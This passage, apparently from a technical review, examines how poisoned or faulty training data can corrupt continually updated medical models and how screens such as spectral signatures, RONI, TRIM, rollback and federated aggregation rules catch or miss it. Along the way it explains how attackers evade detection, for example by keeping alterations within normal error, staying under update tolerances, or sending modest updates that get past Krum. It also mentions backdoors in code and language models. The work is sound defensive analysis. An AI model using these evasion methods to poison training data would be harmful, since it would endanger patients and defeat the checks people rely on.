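where h is the record's representation and h̄ is the class average. The defender removes the records with the highest scores and trains again. This differs from the SVD score in the table, which measures what lies outside the main directions. Here a high score means that a record lies far out along the top direction, because a shared trigger should create that direction. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) gives the score without the absolute value and flags only records well above the mean. Since the sign of v is arbitrary, that version needs some way to tell which end of the direction is the suspicious one.

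According to the original paper, the method is reliable when there is some cut-off t such that fewer than a share ε of the honest records score above it and fewer than a share ε of the false ones score below it. This depends on the trigger producing the largest variation in its class. Suppose the honest representations have a variance of 4 along their widest direction and 1 along every other, and the trigger shifts a record by Δ along one of those others. The variation is then largest along the trigger's direction only if ε(1 − ε)Δ² is greater than 3, where ε is the share of false records. With 10% false records, the shift must exceed 5.8. With 1%, it must exceed 17.4. Attackers may not need more than 1%. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to models of computer code, every attack configuration succeeded 100% of the time, even at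 a poisoning rate of 1%.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) describes the other screen. It relies on the idea that a network gives backdoored and genuine records the same label for different reasons. A genuine picture labelled as a stop sign has the features of a stop sign, while a backdoored one has the features of some other sign plus the trigger. The defender takes the last hidden layer's values for every record in a class, compresses them to fewer dimensions and divides them into two clusters with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each record to the nearer of two centres and adjusts the centres.

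However, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that k-means divides any class into two clusters, poisoned or not, and reports that the clusters do not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel. The defender still has to decide whether the division means anything. One way is the silhouette score, which is high when records lie much closer to their own cluster than to the other. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), the silhouette scores of clean sets and sets with backdoored images overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than backdoored ones. Those backdoors had arisen in ordinary training, which activation clustering was not designed for, but the false alarms on clean sets are still a problem. For example, clean chest X-rays of one class could easily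 form two well-separated clusters if they were taken on two scanners.

Both methods require the defender to train on the suspect data before screening it. A learning medical system would have to train a separate copy of the model and leave the live version unchanged until the screening was finished. This works much better for quarterly batches than for continuous updates.

### Poison with no outliers

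A targeted attack needs no trigger and can leave almost nothing to detect. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) made a network misclassify one chosen picture by slightly changing other pictures in its training set. Every altered picture kept its correct label, and no pixel changed by more than 16 brightness levels out of 255. Each training record pushes the network's parameters in a direction called the gradient. Together, the altered pictures pushed the parameters in the same direction as the chosen picture would have with a wrong label.

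The attack succeeded about 90% of the time when 1% of the pictures were altered in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images. The network's accuracy on ordinary test pictures stayed near 92%, so measuring accuracy on a held-out test set would not have revealed the attack.

Geiping and colleagues then tried to filter out the altered pictures, which made up 4% of the training set, by removing outliers. Removing the most unusual 10% of pictures caught 248 altered ones, compared with an expected 200 from removing 10% at random. Removing the most unusual 20% caught 467, compared with an expected 400. In the trained network's feature space, the altered pictures lay about as far from the class centre as the clean ones.

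These conditions were hard for the filter because so many of the pictures were altered. Judging by the random-removal figures, it appears to have been working on 5,000 pictures, the size of one CIFAR-10 class, of which 2,000 were altered. When 40% of a class is altered, the altered pictures are hardly outliers. The main attack altered a quarter as many pictures, and an outlier filter might have done better there. Random removal is still the right comparison, since deleting a fifth of the data at random would catch roughly a fifth of the poison.

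Adding noise during training, as in differential privacy, limits the influence of any single record and was the only defence that helped. Reducing the attack's success rate to below 15% lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

### Newer screens

A screen can keep false records from hiding one another by measuring distance only to records that someone has verified. Six copies of a false record are then as suspicious as one. *SAGE* (2026) uses verified examples to clean training sets, and its results are much better than those in 2020. On CIFAR-10 with 500 altered pictures, it found more than 480 of them while removing 769 to 995 pictures in total. An earlier method, Meta-Sift, removed 1,000 pictures and found at most 105 of the altered ones.

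Between 35% and 51% of the pictures that SAGE removed were clean. That was about 270 to 505 of the 49,500 clean pictures, a false-alarm rate of 1% or less. If only 50 pictures had been false and SAGE had removed the same number of clean ones, between one in 7 and one in 12 of the removed pictures would have been false. These figures come from general poisoning attacks and do not cover an attacker who knows how SAGE compares records and tries to make false ones resemble the verified examples.

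Setting the cut-off is also difficult. Koh and colleagues fixed it at 5%, but a hospital does not know its contamination rate. *TraceGuard* (2026), a screen for models trained on images and text together, uses the data to choose how many records to remove. "Adaptive" in its subtitle refers to this choice, not to the attacker. When a backdoor called BadCLIP++ poisoned 20% of the data, TraceGuard removed 20.07% of the records, including every poisoned one. The attack's success rate fell from 99.2% to 4%, whereas removing a fixed 5% of records left the rate at 97.6%.

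With a different backdoor, the same screen caught all the false records when they made up 10% of the data, but only 3.38% of them when they made up 20%. At 20%, the attack succeeded 90% of the time. A cut-off set from the true poisoning rate would have reduced this to 0.01%, so the scores had ranked the records correctly and the error was in how many were removed. In use, there would have been no warning that the screen was failing at the higher rate.

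Several 2026 papers report attacks that survive existing screens. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) is the most relevant to hospitals because it targets a system that keeps retraining on automatic labels, in this case malware detectors trained on labels from antivirus programs. The attack exploits files on which the detector and the antivirus programs disagree, so the misleading labels come from the ordinary labelling process. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 92% of the time on average, and the rate stayed close to that for most combinations of detector and defence. The paper attributes this to the defences' reliance on poisoned records being separably abnormal, for example through an odd position, an odd loss or a repeated trigger. Diagnosis codes could allow a similar attack wherever coding rules and clinical reality differ.

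*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) extends the problem to models that predict a number, such as a dose. For language models, *Phantom Transfer* (2026) argues that poisoning can survive defences that filter or rewrite the training data. Its tests include a defender who knows exactly how the attack works and what it targets, and a control that removes 10% of the records at random. This design is worth copying because a screen that fails when the defender knows this much is unlikely to work against an unfamiliar attack.

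### Screening before fine-tuning

The experiment closest in form to a learning medical system involves simulated robots. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) attacked world models, which predict the next state from the present state and an action. A planner uses these predictions to choose actions, much as a dosing program might use predicted blood sugar to choose an insulin dose. Each model learned from a million clean records, then updated itself on 5,000 new ones collected during use. The attacker could alter the recorded outcome in 10% of the new records.

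The natural screen scores each new record by the old model's prediction error, ‖s′ − P(s, a)‖, where P(s, a) is the model's prediction for state s and action a, and s′ is the recorded outcome. Even a good model makes errors on unaltered data, and Hu and colleagues kept their alterations close to the size of those errors. In a task where a simulated dog runs, the alterations raised the average relative error in the new data from 0.051 to 0.052. After the update, the dog's performance score fell 25%, from 637 to 478.

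They also tried a CUSUM detector, which adds up small excesses over time and raises an alarm when the total grows too large. This makes sense against an attacker who keeps every record under the limit. On a task where a robot arm pushes an object, the detector caught 40% of the poisoned data from a careless version of the attack, with a false-alarm rate of 6%. When the attacker gave more weight to stealth, it caught 8%, and the chance that a poisoned case scored higher than a clean one was 0.509, compared with 0.5 for guessing. On a walking task, it flagged 10% of the poisoned data and 10% of the clean data.

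Trimming, which drops the records with the largest errors at each training step, made the damage worse on the walking task. Hu and colleagues suspect that the false records caused trimming to discard clean ones.

Making the attack stealthier made it weaker. At the stealthy setting, it lowered the score on the pushing task by only 8%. Randomly altering the same share of records lowered the score by 17%, also without raising the average prediction error. Results varied widely between runs, but the stealthy attack was not the more harmful one on this task. Using larger batches with the same number of false records also weakened the attack but did not stop it.

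Another obstacle for an attacker is that some records must agree with each other. The outcome of one step is the starting state of the next, so altering only the outcome leaves a mismatch that a simple check would find. Hu and colleagues tested a version of the attack that changed both entries. With 5% of the records altered, the walking score fell from 868 to 784, but the average error rose to 0.102, compared with 0.090 for clean data in the main test. Medical records have many such links. A false potassium value has to fit the earlier and later results, the drug chart and perhaps the heart trace. An attacker who can write to only one of those systems cannot make them all agree.

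Hu and colleagues did not test a detector redesigned to counter their attack, and they say stronger detectors may work. Their attacker also had the model's full parameters in the main tests, which is realistic for a model its maker has published but less so for one locked inside a device.

### Why accidents are easier to catch

Koh and colleagues argue that outlier scores suit errors that arise independently, like noise. Their experiments contained no accidental errors, so they did not test this, but the mechanisms above support it. A clerk who misplaces a decimal point isn't trying to stay below the cut-off. The next clerk's mistake usually lands somewhere else, so neither error gives the other close neighbours or stretches the covariance matrix much. Accidents also tend to repeat from year to year, so a hospital can train a detector on labelled examples of its past errors, whereas an attacker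 has reason to try something new.

This advantage disappears when many errors have one cause. Suppose creatinine averages 1.0 mg/dL with a standard deviation of 0.2, and results start to arrive in µmol/L, so that 1.0 becomes 88.4. The wrong values have a standard deviation of about 17.7. If this happens to one record in a thousand, the wrong values lie on average about 31 standard deviations from the mean, even when the screen estimates the mean and standard deviation from the contaminated data. If a software change affects one record in ten, the average distance falls to just under 3 standard deviations. For normally distributed values, a screen with a cut-off of 3 then admits slightly more than half of the wrong records. If one record in five is affected, it admits about 98% of them. Accidental errors can therefore mask one another much as an attacker's records would.

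This case is easy to detect with old reference data, because 88.4 is 437 standard deviations from last year's average. Arrival times also help, because the fault begins at a particular hour. Both checks work on a broken interface, but an attacker could evade them by keeping the values plausible and spreading them over months.

Small errors shared by many records are harder to detect. If an analyser starts to read 0.1 mg/dL too high, every record from it moves by half a standard deviation. A screen that flags values more than 3 standard deviations from a correct, fixed centre would normally flag 27 in 10,000 accurate records. After the shift, it would flag 64 in 10,000 and let the other 9,936 into the update.

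## Experiments that test the update before accepting it

Some screens measure how new data change the model rather than how unusual the data look, because ordinary-looking records can make a model worse and strange ones can improve it. These screens train a copy of the model on the new data and compare it with the original, which stays in use for patients in the meantime. This can help with errors like that of the analyser that reads 0.1 mg/dL too high. Outlier scores pass nearly all its records, but after training on enough of them, the copy's estimate of the average rises from 1.0 to 1.1 mg/dL, and a few hundred trusted measurements are enough to detect the shift.

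### Reject On Negative Impact

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, proposed an early version of this test. The paper studied SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate email. It assumed that an organisation retrains the filter regularly, for example weekly, on the email it receives. An attacker can then send spam containing an entire English dictionary. The filter learns that ordinary words are signs of spam and starts to hide legitimate email. With 10,000 messages in the training set, 101 of these emails made the filter useless.

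Their defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each new message before the filter learns from it:

1. Take a small training set of known messages (20 in their experiment) and a separate test set (50).
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one.
3. Compare how well the two filters classify the test set.
4. Repeat with other samples (they used five repetitions) and average the difference.
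5. If the new message lowers performance by more than a set limit, leave it out of training.

The training sets have to be small because one message in 21 can have a visible effect, while one in 10,000 almost never does. Nelson and colleagues report that RONI greatly reduced the damage from dictionary emails. Dictionary emails are easy for RONI to catch because each one changes the scores of tens of thousands of words.

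Suppose the creatinine learner averages its training records, and 20 trusted records average 1.0 mg/dL. Adding the value with the wrong unit, 88.4, raises the average to 5.16, so RONI rejects it. Adding an attacker's 1.3 instead raises the average only to 1.014, which passes. So does each of the next 68 values of 1.3, although together they do real damage. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) states more generally that RONI misses targeted attacks in which no single record does much harm.

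RONI can also reject good records. A correct value of 8.0 from a dialysis patient raises the average to 1.33. If the test set contains no dialysis patients, the model's error on that set rises, and RONI rejects the record. The test set has the same role as reference data in an outlier screen, so RONI may wrongly reject records from any group missing from it.

The other problem is the amount of computation. Five repetitions for each of 100,000 records means half a million extra training runs, which is feasible for a filter that counts words but not for a deep network. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) adds that RONI's results depend on how the defender draws the small training sets, which the method does not specify. In the worst case, measuring one record's influence exactly requires repeating all of the training, according to *Training Data Influence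 Analysis and Estimation* (2022).

Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. For a training record z and a test record v, the usual formula is

influence(z, v) = −∇ℓ(v)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss for that record and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value means that giving z more weight would increase the error on v. *Filtering instances and rejecting predictions to obtain reliable models in healthcare* (2025) averages such scores over 25 cross-validation runs, each with different records held out, to find records that harm the model. Unlike the training loss from the previous section, this score separates harmful records from merely difficult ones. A correct but rare diagnosis may be hard to fit and still improve predictions for similar patients, provided that some of them are among the held-out records.

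### Testing a whole batch

Testing a batch as a whole takes much less computation because it needs only one training run. The hospital saves the current parameters as a checkpoint, trains a copy on the quarter's records and runs both versions on a held-out test set. If the copy's performance has not fallen by more than a set tolerance, the copy replaces the old version. The test measures the combined effect of all the records, including the 69 values of 1.3.

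A failed test doesn't show which records were responsible. To narrow the search, staff can repeat the trial update, leaving out a different analyser, ward or site each time. Ten sources require ten more runs. If performance recovers when one source is left out, staff can check that source's records first.

The size of the test set limits how small a drop in performance the hospital can detect. Suppose the test set includes 200 patients with a disease, and the old version finds 180 of them. The new version finds 3 that the old one missed but misses 13 that the old one found, so sensitivity falls from 90% to 85%. The standard error of this difference is about √(13 + 3)/200, or 2 percentage points, so the fall is probably real. If the two versions still disagree on 8% of patients with the disease, the test set needs about 3,200 such patients for a fall of one percentage point to equal two standard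 errors. For a condition with only 20 patients in the test set, one more missed case lowers sensitivity by five percentage points.

The test set also has to come from outside the batch. Developers often set aside part of the new data for testing, but if the whole batch is bad, the part they set aside is bad too.

### Detecting a poisoned task and rolling back

Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, studied a kind of data poisoning that could also happen by accident. In their main tests, a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object in six stages, or tasks, with 50 kinds in the first task and 10 in each of the others. The network kept no pictures from earlier tasks, which is what "exemplar-free" means. The attacker controlled the data for one task and knew nothing about the model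 or the other tasks. The attacker only degraded the pictures, for example by blurring them, and left the labels correct. A badly adjusted scanner could do the same to a hospital's batch.

They tested four versions of the attack. These are the results for one training method, which tries to keep the network's outputs close to those of its earlier version:

| Attack | Change to the poisoned task | Final accuracy over all tasks |
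|---|---|---|
| None | None | 48.8% |
| BASE | Blur in all ten classes | 39.1% |
| BAIT | Blur in five of the ten classes | 39.9% |
| MULTIBASE | Five kinds of damage spread over all ten classes | 40.5% |
| MULTIBAIT | Five kinds of damage spread over five classes | 43.2% |

BAIT does nearly as much harm as BASE with half as many altered pictures. Pawlak and colleagues suggest that the network learns to tell the classes apart by the blur instead of the objects. A hospital could cause the same problem by scanning most of its cancer patients on one machine and most of its healthy patients on another.

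On a simpler collection with ten classes, BAIT did not harm the other classes when the network trained on everything at once. When the network learned the classes two at a time, BAIT lowered accuracy on the earlier tasks from 62.3% to 43.8%, and on the later tasks from 63.9% to 50.2%. If the network kept 2,000 old pictures and retrained on them, the damage stayed almost entirely within the poisoned task. This suggests that a hospital should keep some verified old records if privacy rules allow. Pawlak and colleagues caution that their test ensured the stored pictures were clean, which a real system could not guarantee.

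The attack works only if nearly all the pictures in the affected classes are altered. Altering 80% of them did much less harm than altering all of them. An outlier screen that compares records within the batch is little help, because a class where every picture is blurred has no outliers. Accuracy on pictures set aside from the poisoned task also looked reasonable, while accuracy on clean pictures fell sharply.

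Pawlak and colleagues screen each task by measuring how much it changed the network. A task vector is normally the difference between a model's parameters before and after it learns a task, but their procedure compares the outputs of the network's layers instead. The defender runs the task's data through the old and new networks, averages each layer's outputs over all the pictures, and measures the distance between the two averages. Adding up these distances layer by layer gives a rising line, which tends to be steeper for poisoned tasks than for clean ones. To set a limit on steepness, the defender trains on an early task, assumed to be clean, several times from different random starting points. If a later task's line is steeper than the limit, the system treats the task as poisoned, returns to its checkpoint and skips the task.

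With the limit at the 90th percentile of the clean slopes, the screen caught 85% of BASE attacks and 70% of BAIT attacks, and wrongly flagged about 2% of clean tasks. With the limit at the 75th percentile, it caught 95% of BASE attacks and 80% of BAIT attacks but wrongly flagged 20% of clean tasks. The paper describes the test data as 92% clean and 8% poisoned tasks, but its detection and false-alarm rates are consistent with 45 clean and 20 poisoned tasks. With those counts, the 2% false-alarm rate would come from one wrongly flagged task.

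False alarms are much less of a burden for batches than for records. At one false alarm per 45 updates, a hospital that updates four times a year would get one about every 11 years. But if rollback is automatic, each false alarm discards a whole quarter of good data. The rate could also be much higher in practice, because all the clean tasks came from the same picture collection, and a new scanner or disease may change a network's layers as much as poisoning does. It is therefore better to quarantine a flagged update than to delete it. Pawlak and colleagues measured detection but did not report the model's accuracy after rollback. A model that skips a task also never learns that task's ten classes.

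If staff discover a fault months later, checkpoints can help them find its source. Suppose a hospital has saved 100 daily versions of a model, and the first version reads a particular scan correctly but the last reads it wrongly. Staff can test the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Seven tests are enough to identify an update that introduced the error. If the model's answer changed back and forth between versions, this method finds only one of the changes.

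### Backdoors in a stream of tasks

A trial update is weakest against a backdoor, because the test set probably doesn't contain the trigger. In *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) poisoned 5% of the pictures in each of ten tasks by adding a small white square and changing the label. Without their defence, the model classified 89.9% of clean pictures correctly, but the trigger worked 27.5% of the time. A hospital that tested only clean pictures would have no reason to suspect a backdoor. With the defence, clean accuracy was 91.2% and the trigger worked 0.08% of the time.

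One method screens the records instead of testing the finished update. It uses features from a pretrained network to divide each class into two clusters, and treats the tighter cluster as suspicious because pictures with the same trigger should resemble each other. To avoid splitting clean classes that naturally form two groups, it keeps the whole class if the smaller cluster holds more than 35% of the records and the class is not unusually large.

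A second step tries to recover useful records from the suspicious cluster. The model proposes a new label for each record and computes the record's gradient for part of the classifier. The screen compares this gradient g with a reference gradient for the class, g_ref, and keeps the record if

1 − cos(g, g_ref) < λ

This amounts to a very small trial update that checks direction but not effect. In a test on ten classes, the trigger almost never worked when λ was 0.3 or lower, but it worked 2.7% of the time when λ was 0.7.

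Lin and colleagues tested three backdoor attacks on three image datasets, and none succeeded more than 1.2% of the time against their method. Their comparison with 11 other methods is less convincing because it used one random seed and trained their method for six passes through the data but the others for only one. They did not test attackers who adapt to the screen. The benefit of relabelling is unclear. Adding it raised accuracy from 61.8% to 90.7% in one set of runs, but removing it made almost no difference in another.

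Lin and colleagues' model adds a small module for each task and never changes it afterwards. They point out that a backdoor in such a module can therefore persist through all later training. This design might also make rollback more selective, since a hospital could remove one module and keep the rest, but they did not test this.

### New errors behind a steady average

An update trained on clean data can still cause errors that don't show up in an average. Suppose a model finds 900 of 1,000 patients with a disease. After an update, it finds 45 patients that it used to miss but misses 35 that it used to find. Sensitivity rises from 90% to 91%, so the update passes a test of overall sensitivity even though those 35 patients are worse off.

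The share of cases that go from right to wrong is the negative flip rate:

negative flip rate = (cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all cases)

The negative flip rate is the share of cases that the old model gets right and the updated model gets wrong. The new accuracy is the old accuracy minus this rate plus the share of cases that go from wrong to right, so two updates can change accuracy by the same amount but have very different negative flip rates.

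Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, measured how often an update made a detector miss malicious phone apps it had previously caught. They updated the detectors on three-month batches, without any poisoning. On a collection of 75,000 apps, a network trained only on each new batch newly missed an average of 3.2% of the malware per update. Two methods designed to prevent forgetting did slightly worse, at 3.4% and 3.5%. Retraining on all past data reduced the rate to 1.2%. One linear detector reached 6.4%.

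The paper describes the loss as up to 3–6% of previously detected malware, but its formula divides by all malware. Since the network detected about 84% of the malware, a rate of 3.4% means it missed about 4% of the malware it had previously caught. These rates don't apply to hospitals, but a hospital could use the same measure. It could set a maximum rate of negative flips (cases the model got right before the update and wrong after it) as well as a minimum average accuracy, and ask a clinician to look at the patients affected.

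Ghiani and colleagues also penalized the model during training for departing from the old version's outputs, with extra weight on cases the old version got right. With one method, this cut new misses from 3.4% to 1.2%, while the overall malware detection rate fell only from 83.9% to 83.1%. On a second collection, new misses fell from 2.9% to 1.8%, but the detection rate fell from 85.0% to 81.2%. In a hospital, missing more cases overall might outweigh the benefit of fewer new misses. If the old version contains a backdoor, the penalty could also help preserve it.

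### Using one test set again and again

Good test sets are expensive, so makers want to reuse them. FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* explains that after many rounds, a model can fit the test set itself. The page describes an experiment by Gossmann and colleagues (2021), who repeatedly modified several kinds of model and scored them on the same small test set. They measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. The measured AUC rose well above the true value for the population.

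This can happen without cheating. Suppose a maker tests 20 versions of an update, all with a true sensitivity of 90%, on the same 200 patients with the disease. Each score has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 94% on average. In practice, the versions will make many of the same errors, so the inflation will be smaller, but the maker will still tend to choose a version that happened to do well on those 200 patients. The next update then has to beat an inflated score, and if it falls short, the maker starts tuning it until it passes.

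Thresholdout, the method that Gossmann and colleagues tested, limits how much each test reveals about the test set. A program holds the test set and compares a model's score on it with the model's score on the training data. If the two are close, the program returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the test set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the test score with random noise added. The program also adds noise to the threshold. FDA reports that the method reduced the bias but made the performance estimates more uncertain.

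Noise in the test results can hide the small declines in performance that a slow attack causes. Replacing part of the test set with newly verified patients every few updates avoids the noise but requires verifying more patients. Keeping the results secret also matters, because an attacker who finds out whether each batch passed can gradually learn what the test set covers.

### Small losses add up

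Suppose a hospital accepts any update that loses no more than 5% of the previous version's sensitivity. The first update can reduce it from 0.90 to 0.855, which may seem tolerable. The second is compared with 0.855, not with 0.90. After ten updates that each lose the full 5%, sensitivity is

0.90 × 0.95¹⁰ = 0.54

Every update has passed, but the model now misses nearly half the patients with the disease. An attacker who knows the tolerance can aim for this. It can also happen by accident, especially if the hospital rejects only statistically significant losses. With the 200 test patients from before, a loss must reach about 4 points to exceed two standard errors. Five successive updates that each lose 3 points could all pass, lowering sensitivity from 90% to 75%.

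Drug trials have the same problem, known as bio-creep. A trial may have to show only that a new drug is not much worse than an approved one. If each new drug becomes the standard for the next trial, approved treatments can get steadily worse. Jean Feng and colleagues have studied bio-creep in policies for approving model updates. FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software* describes a related project with Feng's group at the University of California San Francisco. The project covers approval rules that protect a model against decay as medical practice and patients change, and rules that approve frequent small changes by reusing a central benchmark dataset.

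The simplest remedy is to compare every update with the original approved version as well as the latest one. If no version's sensitivity may fall more than 5% below the original's 0.90, it cannot go below 0.855 on the original test set, apart from measurement error, however many updates there are. But that test set represents patients from the time of the original release. If the hospital's patients have since changed, relying on it may lead the hospital to reject an update that would help current patients. The hospital therefore also needs a recent test set, and staff have to investigate when the two sets give conflicting results.

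### Federated learning

In federated learning, each hospital k trains the current model on its own patients' data and sends the central server only an update u_k, a list of changes to the parameters. In the simplest version, the server adds the average of these updates to the model. One hospital can then move the average as far as it likes by sending a large enough update.

Suppose seven hospitals send these changes to one parameter: 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.12, 0.13, 0.14 and 5.0. The average is 0.817, although six of the seven sent 0.14 or less. Several rules limit how much one extreme value can shift the combined update.

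- The median takes the middle value, 0.12.
- The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives 0.124. With real models, the server does this separately for each parameter.
- Krum compares whole updates and chooses the one closest to its neighbours. For n hospitals, of which up to f may be hostile, it adds up each update's squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the update with the lowest total. Here it also gives 0.12.

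All three assume that most hospitals are honest. Krum's guarantee requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, so a group needs at least five hospitals to tolerate a single hostile one. An attacker who sends 0.14 instead of 5.0 gets past all three rules. This does little harm in one round, but the attacker can repeat it in every round.

Suppose instead that the seventh hospital is honest. It specialises in kidney disease, and its patients' data produce a change of 0.60. The plain average is 0.189, so the model learns something from these patients. The median and Krum still give 0.12 and the trimmed mean 0.124, as they did when the seventh value was 5.0. These rules detect updates that differ from the others, and a specialist hospital's update can differ because its patients are different.

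A server that holds some trusted records can compute its own update and compare each hospital's update with it. One common approach rescales all the updates to the same length, so that a hospital cannot gain influence by sending a huge one. It then weights each hospital by the cosine of the angle between its update and the server's, with negative values set to zero. This approach works even when most hospitals are hostile, but it depends heavily on which patients the trusted records cover.

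Suppose a model has two parameters, one for patients in general and one for a rare kidney condition. The trusted records contain no one with the condition, so the server's own update is (1, 0). An honest kidney hospital sends (0.3, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.29 with the server's update. An attacker sends (1, −0.3), which has a cosine similarity of 0.96, so the server gives the attacker more than three times as much weight as the hospital. After rescaling and weighting, the hospital contributes +0.275 to the second parameter and the attacker contributes −0.275. The attacker cancels everything the model would have learned about the condition, even though the server rates its update as one of the most reliable in the group.

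The server can also apply RONI to hospitals instead of records. It combines all the hospitals' updates, then combines them again leaving out each hospital in turn, and scores the resulting models on a trusted test set. For 20 hospitals this means 21 models but no extra training, because the hospitals have already computed their updates. As with the dialysis patient, the result depends on the test set. If the test set has no patients with the kidney condition, the specialist hospital's update may look useless or harmful.

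Comparing each hospital with its own past updates is fairer to specialist hospitals. A kidney hospital whose updates have always pointed in the same direction is less suspicious than a general hospital whose updates suddenly change direction. This comparison would not catch someone who had attacked from the start, and it would flag a hospital that had just opened a dialysis ward. The server's operators could ask that hospital what had changed, but they could not check the answer against the records.

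Privacy measures can interfere with all these checks. Updates can reveal information about the patients whose data produced them, so some systems use secure aggregation, a form of encryption that lets the server read only the sum of the updates. The server then cannot compute a median, compare hospitals or leave one out unless the designers build that calculation into the encryption. It can still test the combined model before release, but a failed test does not show which hospital to quarantine.

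## Experiments on medical records and sensor data

Most of the attacks so far targeted emails, photographs or simulated robots. Medical data give an attacker other openings. The answer a model must learn is often a number, such as a dose, which an attacker can shift by a little or a lot. Many readings also come straight from sensors that nobody watches.

Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare*, ran an early test across several kinds of health data. They attacked six learning algorithms on five healthcare datasets, using one procedure that works against many algorithms. It generates false training records that either steer diagnoses towards one the attacker has chosen or cause errors of any kind. The attacker may need only summary statistics of the training data, and in some cases no access to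 the data, though the attack is then weaker. The procedure works on both fixed and evolving datasets.

Their defence tracks several measures of accuracy and detects deviations in them, and they benchmarked it against these general-purpose attacks. Using several measures is useful because an attack on one disease may change overall accuracy only slightly. Suppose a test set has 1,000 patients, 100 of them with a disease, and the model correctly classifies 90 of those 100 and 850 of the rest. If an attack on this disease cuts the 90 to 70, overall accuracy falls only from 94% to 92%, but sensitivity falls from 90% to 70%.

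As with a trial update, the test labels have to come from outside the incoming data. If an attacker relabels every new diabetic patient under 30 as healthy, the model's accuracy on incoming records may even rise, because it learns to predict the false labels.

### Poisoning a dose

Warfarin is a drug that slows blood clotting. Too much can cause bleeding, and too little can allow clots to form. Doctors adjust the dose using the INR, a measure of how long the blood takes to clot. For most patients on warfarin, the INR should be between 2 and 3. Researchers have trained models to predict the right weekly dose from a patient's characteristics, other medicines and variants of two genes. A public dataset of about 5,700 patients has made warfarin a common test case for data poisoning.

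In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) attacked linear regression models, which predict the dose as a weighted sum of the inputs. They used 1,400 patients from the dataset. The attacker knew the training data and the model, and could choose the false patients' characteristics and doses as long as each value stayed within the normal range.

When 20% of the training records were false, the median change in a patient's predicted dose was 139% for LASSO and 151% for ridge regression, two common forms of linear regression that penalise large weights. For one patient in ten, the change was at least 359% with LASSO and 460% with ridge. If a patient needs 30 mg a week, a rise of 139% would bring the dose to about 72 mg. With 8% false records, the median change was still 75%.

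The attacker did not need the hospital's own training data to design false records. Jagielski and colleagues also designed them using a separate set of patients, then added them to the real training data. On the warfarin data, these records raised the squared error slightly more than those designed using the real set, by 9% with LASSO and 30% with ridge.

Errors this large should be easy to notice. A limit on the predicted dose would stop the worst of them, and a doctor would probably question a weekly dose that had more than doubled. The patient's next INR would also show that the dose was too high, but the patient might have bled by then. A smaller shift, say 10%, would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary prediction error.

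### TRIM

TRIM, a defence by Jagielski and colleagues, searches for a set of records that a single model can fit well. Suppose there are N records, of which n are honest.

1. Pick n records at random and fit the model to them.
2. For all N records, compute the residual, which is the difference between the recorded dose and the model's prediction.
3. Keep the n records with the smallest residuals and fit the model again.
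4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error on the kept records stops falling.

The simplest dose model predicts the same dose for everyone, so fitting it means taking an average. Suppose five patients need 28, 30, 31, 29 and 32 mg a week, and a false record gives 90. The average of all six is 40, which is too high for all five patients. The 90 has the largest residual, so TRIM discards it, and the average of the remaining five is 30. This happens whichever five records TRIM starts with. If the 90 were the correct dose for a patient with an unusually high need, TRIM would still discard it.

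If two false values of 34 replace the 90 and TRIM must remove two records, the average of all seven is 31.14. The honest 28 has the largest residual, 3.14, and each 34 has a residual of 2.86. TRIM therefore discards the 28 and one 34 but keeps the other 34. The remaining records average 31.2, and TRIM stops because another round would remove the same two records. Its final average is slightly farther from 30 than the plain average of all seven.

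TRIM's result depends on which records it starts from. Of the 21 possible starting sets of five records, 7 lead to an average of 30, 5 to 31.2 and 6 to 32.2, while the result for the other 3 depends on how the program breaks a tie. One remedy is to run TRIM from several starting sets and keep the final set with the smallest total squared error. This works here because the honest set has a total of 10, compared with 14.8 and 12.8 for the others.

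But an attacker can get around the remedy by sending two values of 33 instead. The best-fitting set is then 30, 31, 32, 33 and 33, with a total squared error of 6.8 and an average of 31.8. More restarts make TRIM more likely to settle on this wrong set.

Still, 31.8 is much closer to the truth than 40. A false record can survive TRIM only if it fits about as well as the honest records that it displaces, and this limits the damage. Jagielski and colleagues turn the idea into a guarantee. Let α be the number of false records divided by the number of honest ones, and L the average squared error of a model trained on the honest records alone. The honest records are one possible choice of n records, with a total error of nL, so the best choice has a total of nL or less. At most αn of the chosen records are false, so at least (1 − α)n are honest. The total error on those honest records cannot exceed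 nL either, which gives

average squared error on (1 − α)n honest records ≤ L / (1 − α)

If the false records equal 20% of the honest ones, the limit is 1.25 times the error without an attack. The proof needs no assumption about how patients or false records are distributed, but the limit applies to the best possible set of records, which TRIM may not find. With 1,000 honest records and 200 false ones, the limit also covers only 800 of the honest patients. The other 200 may well include the patients whose doses are hardest to predict.

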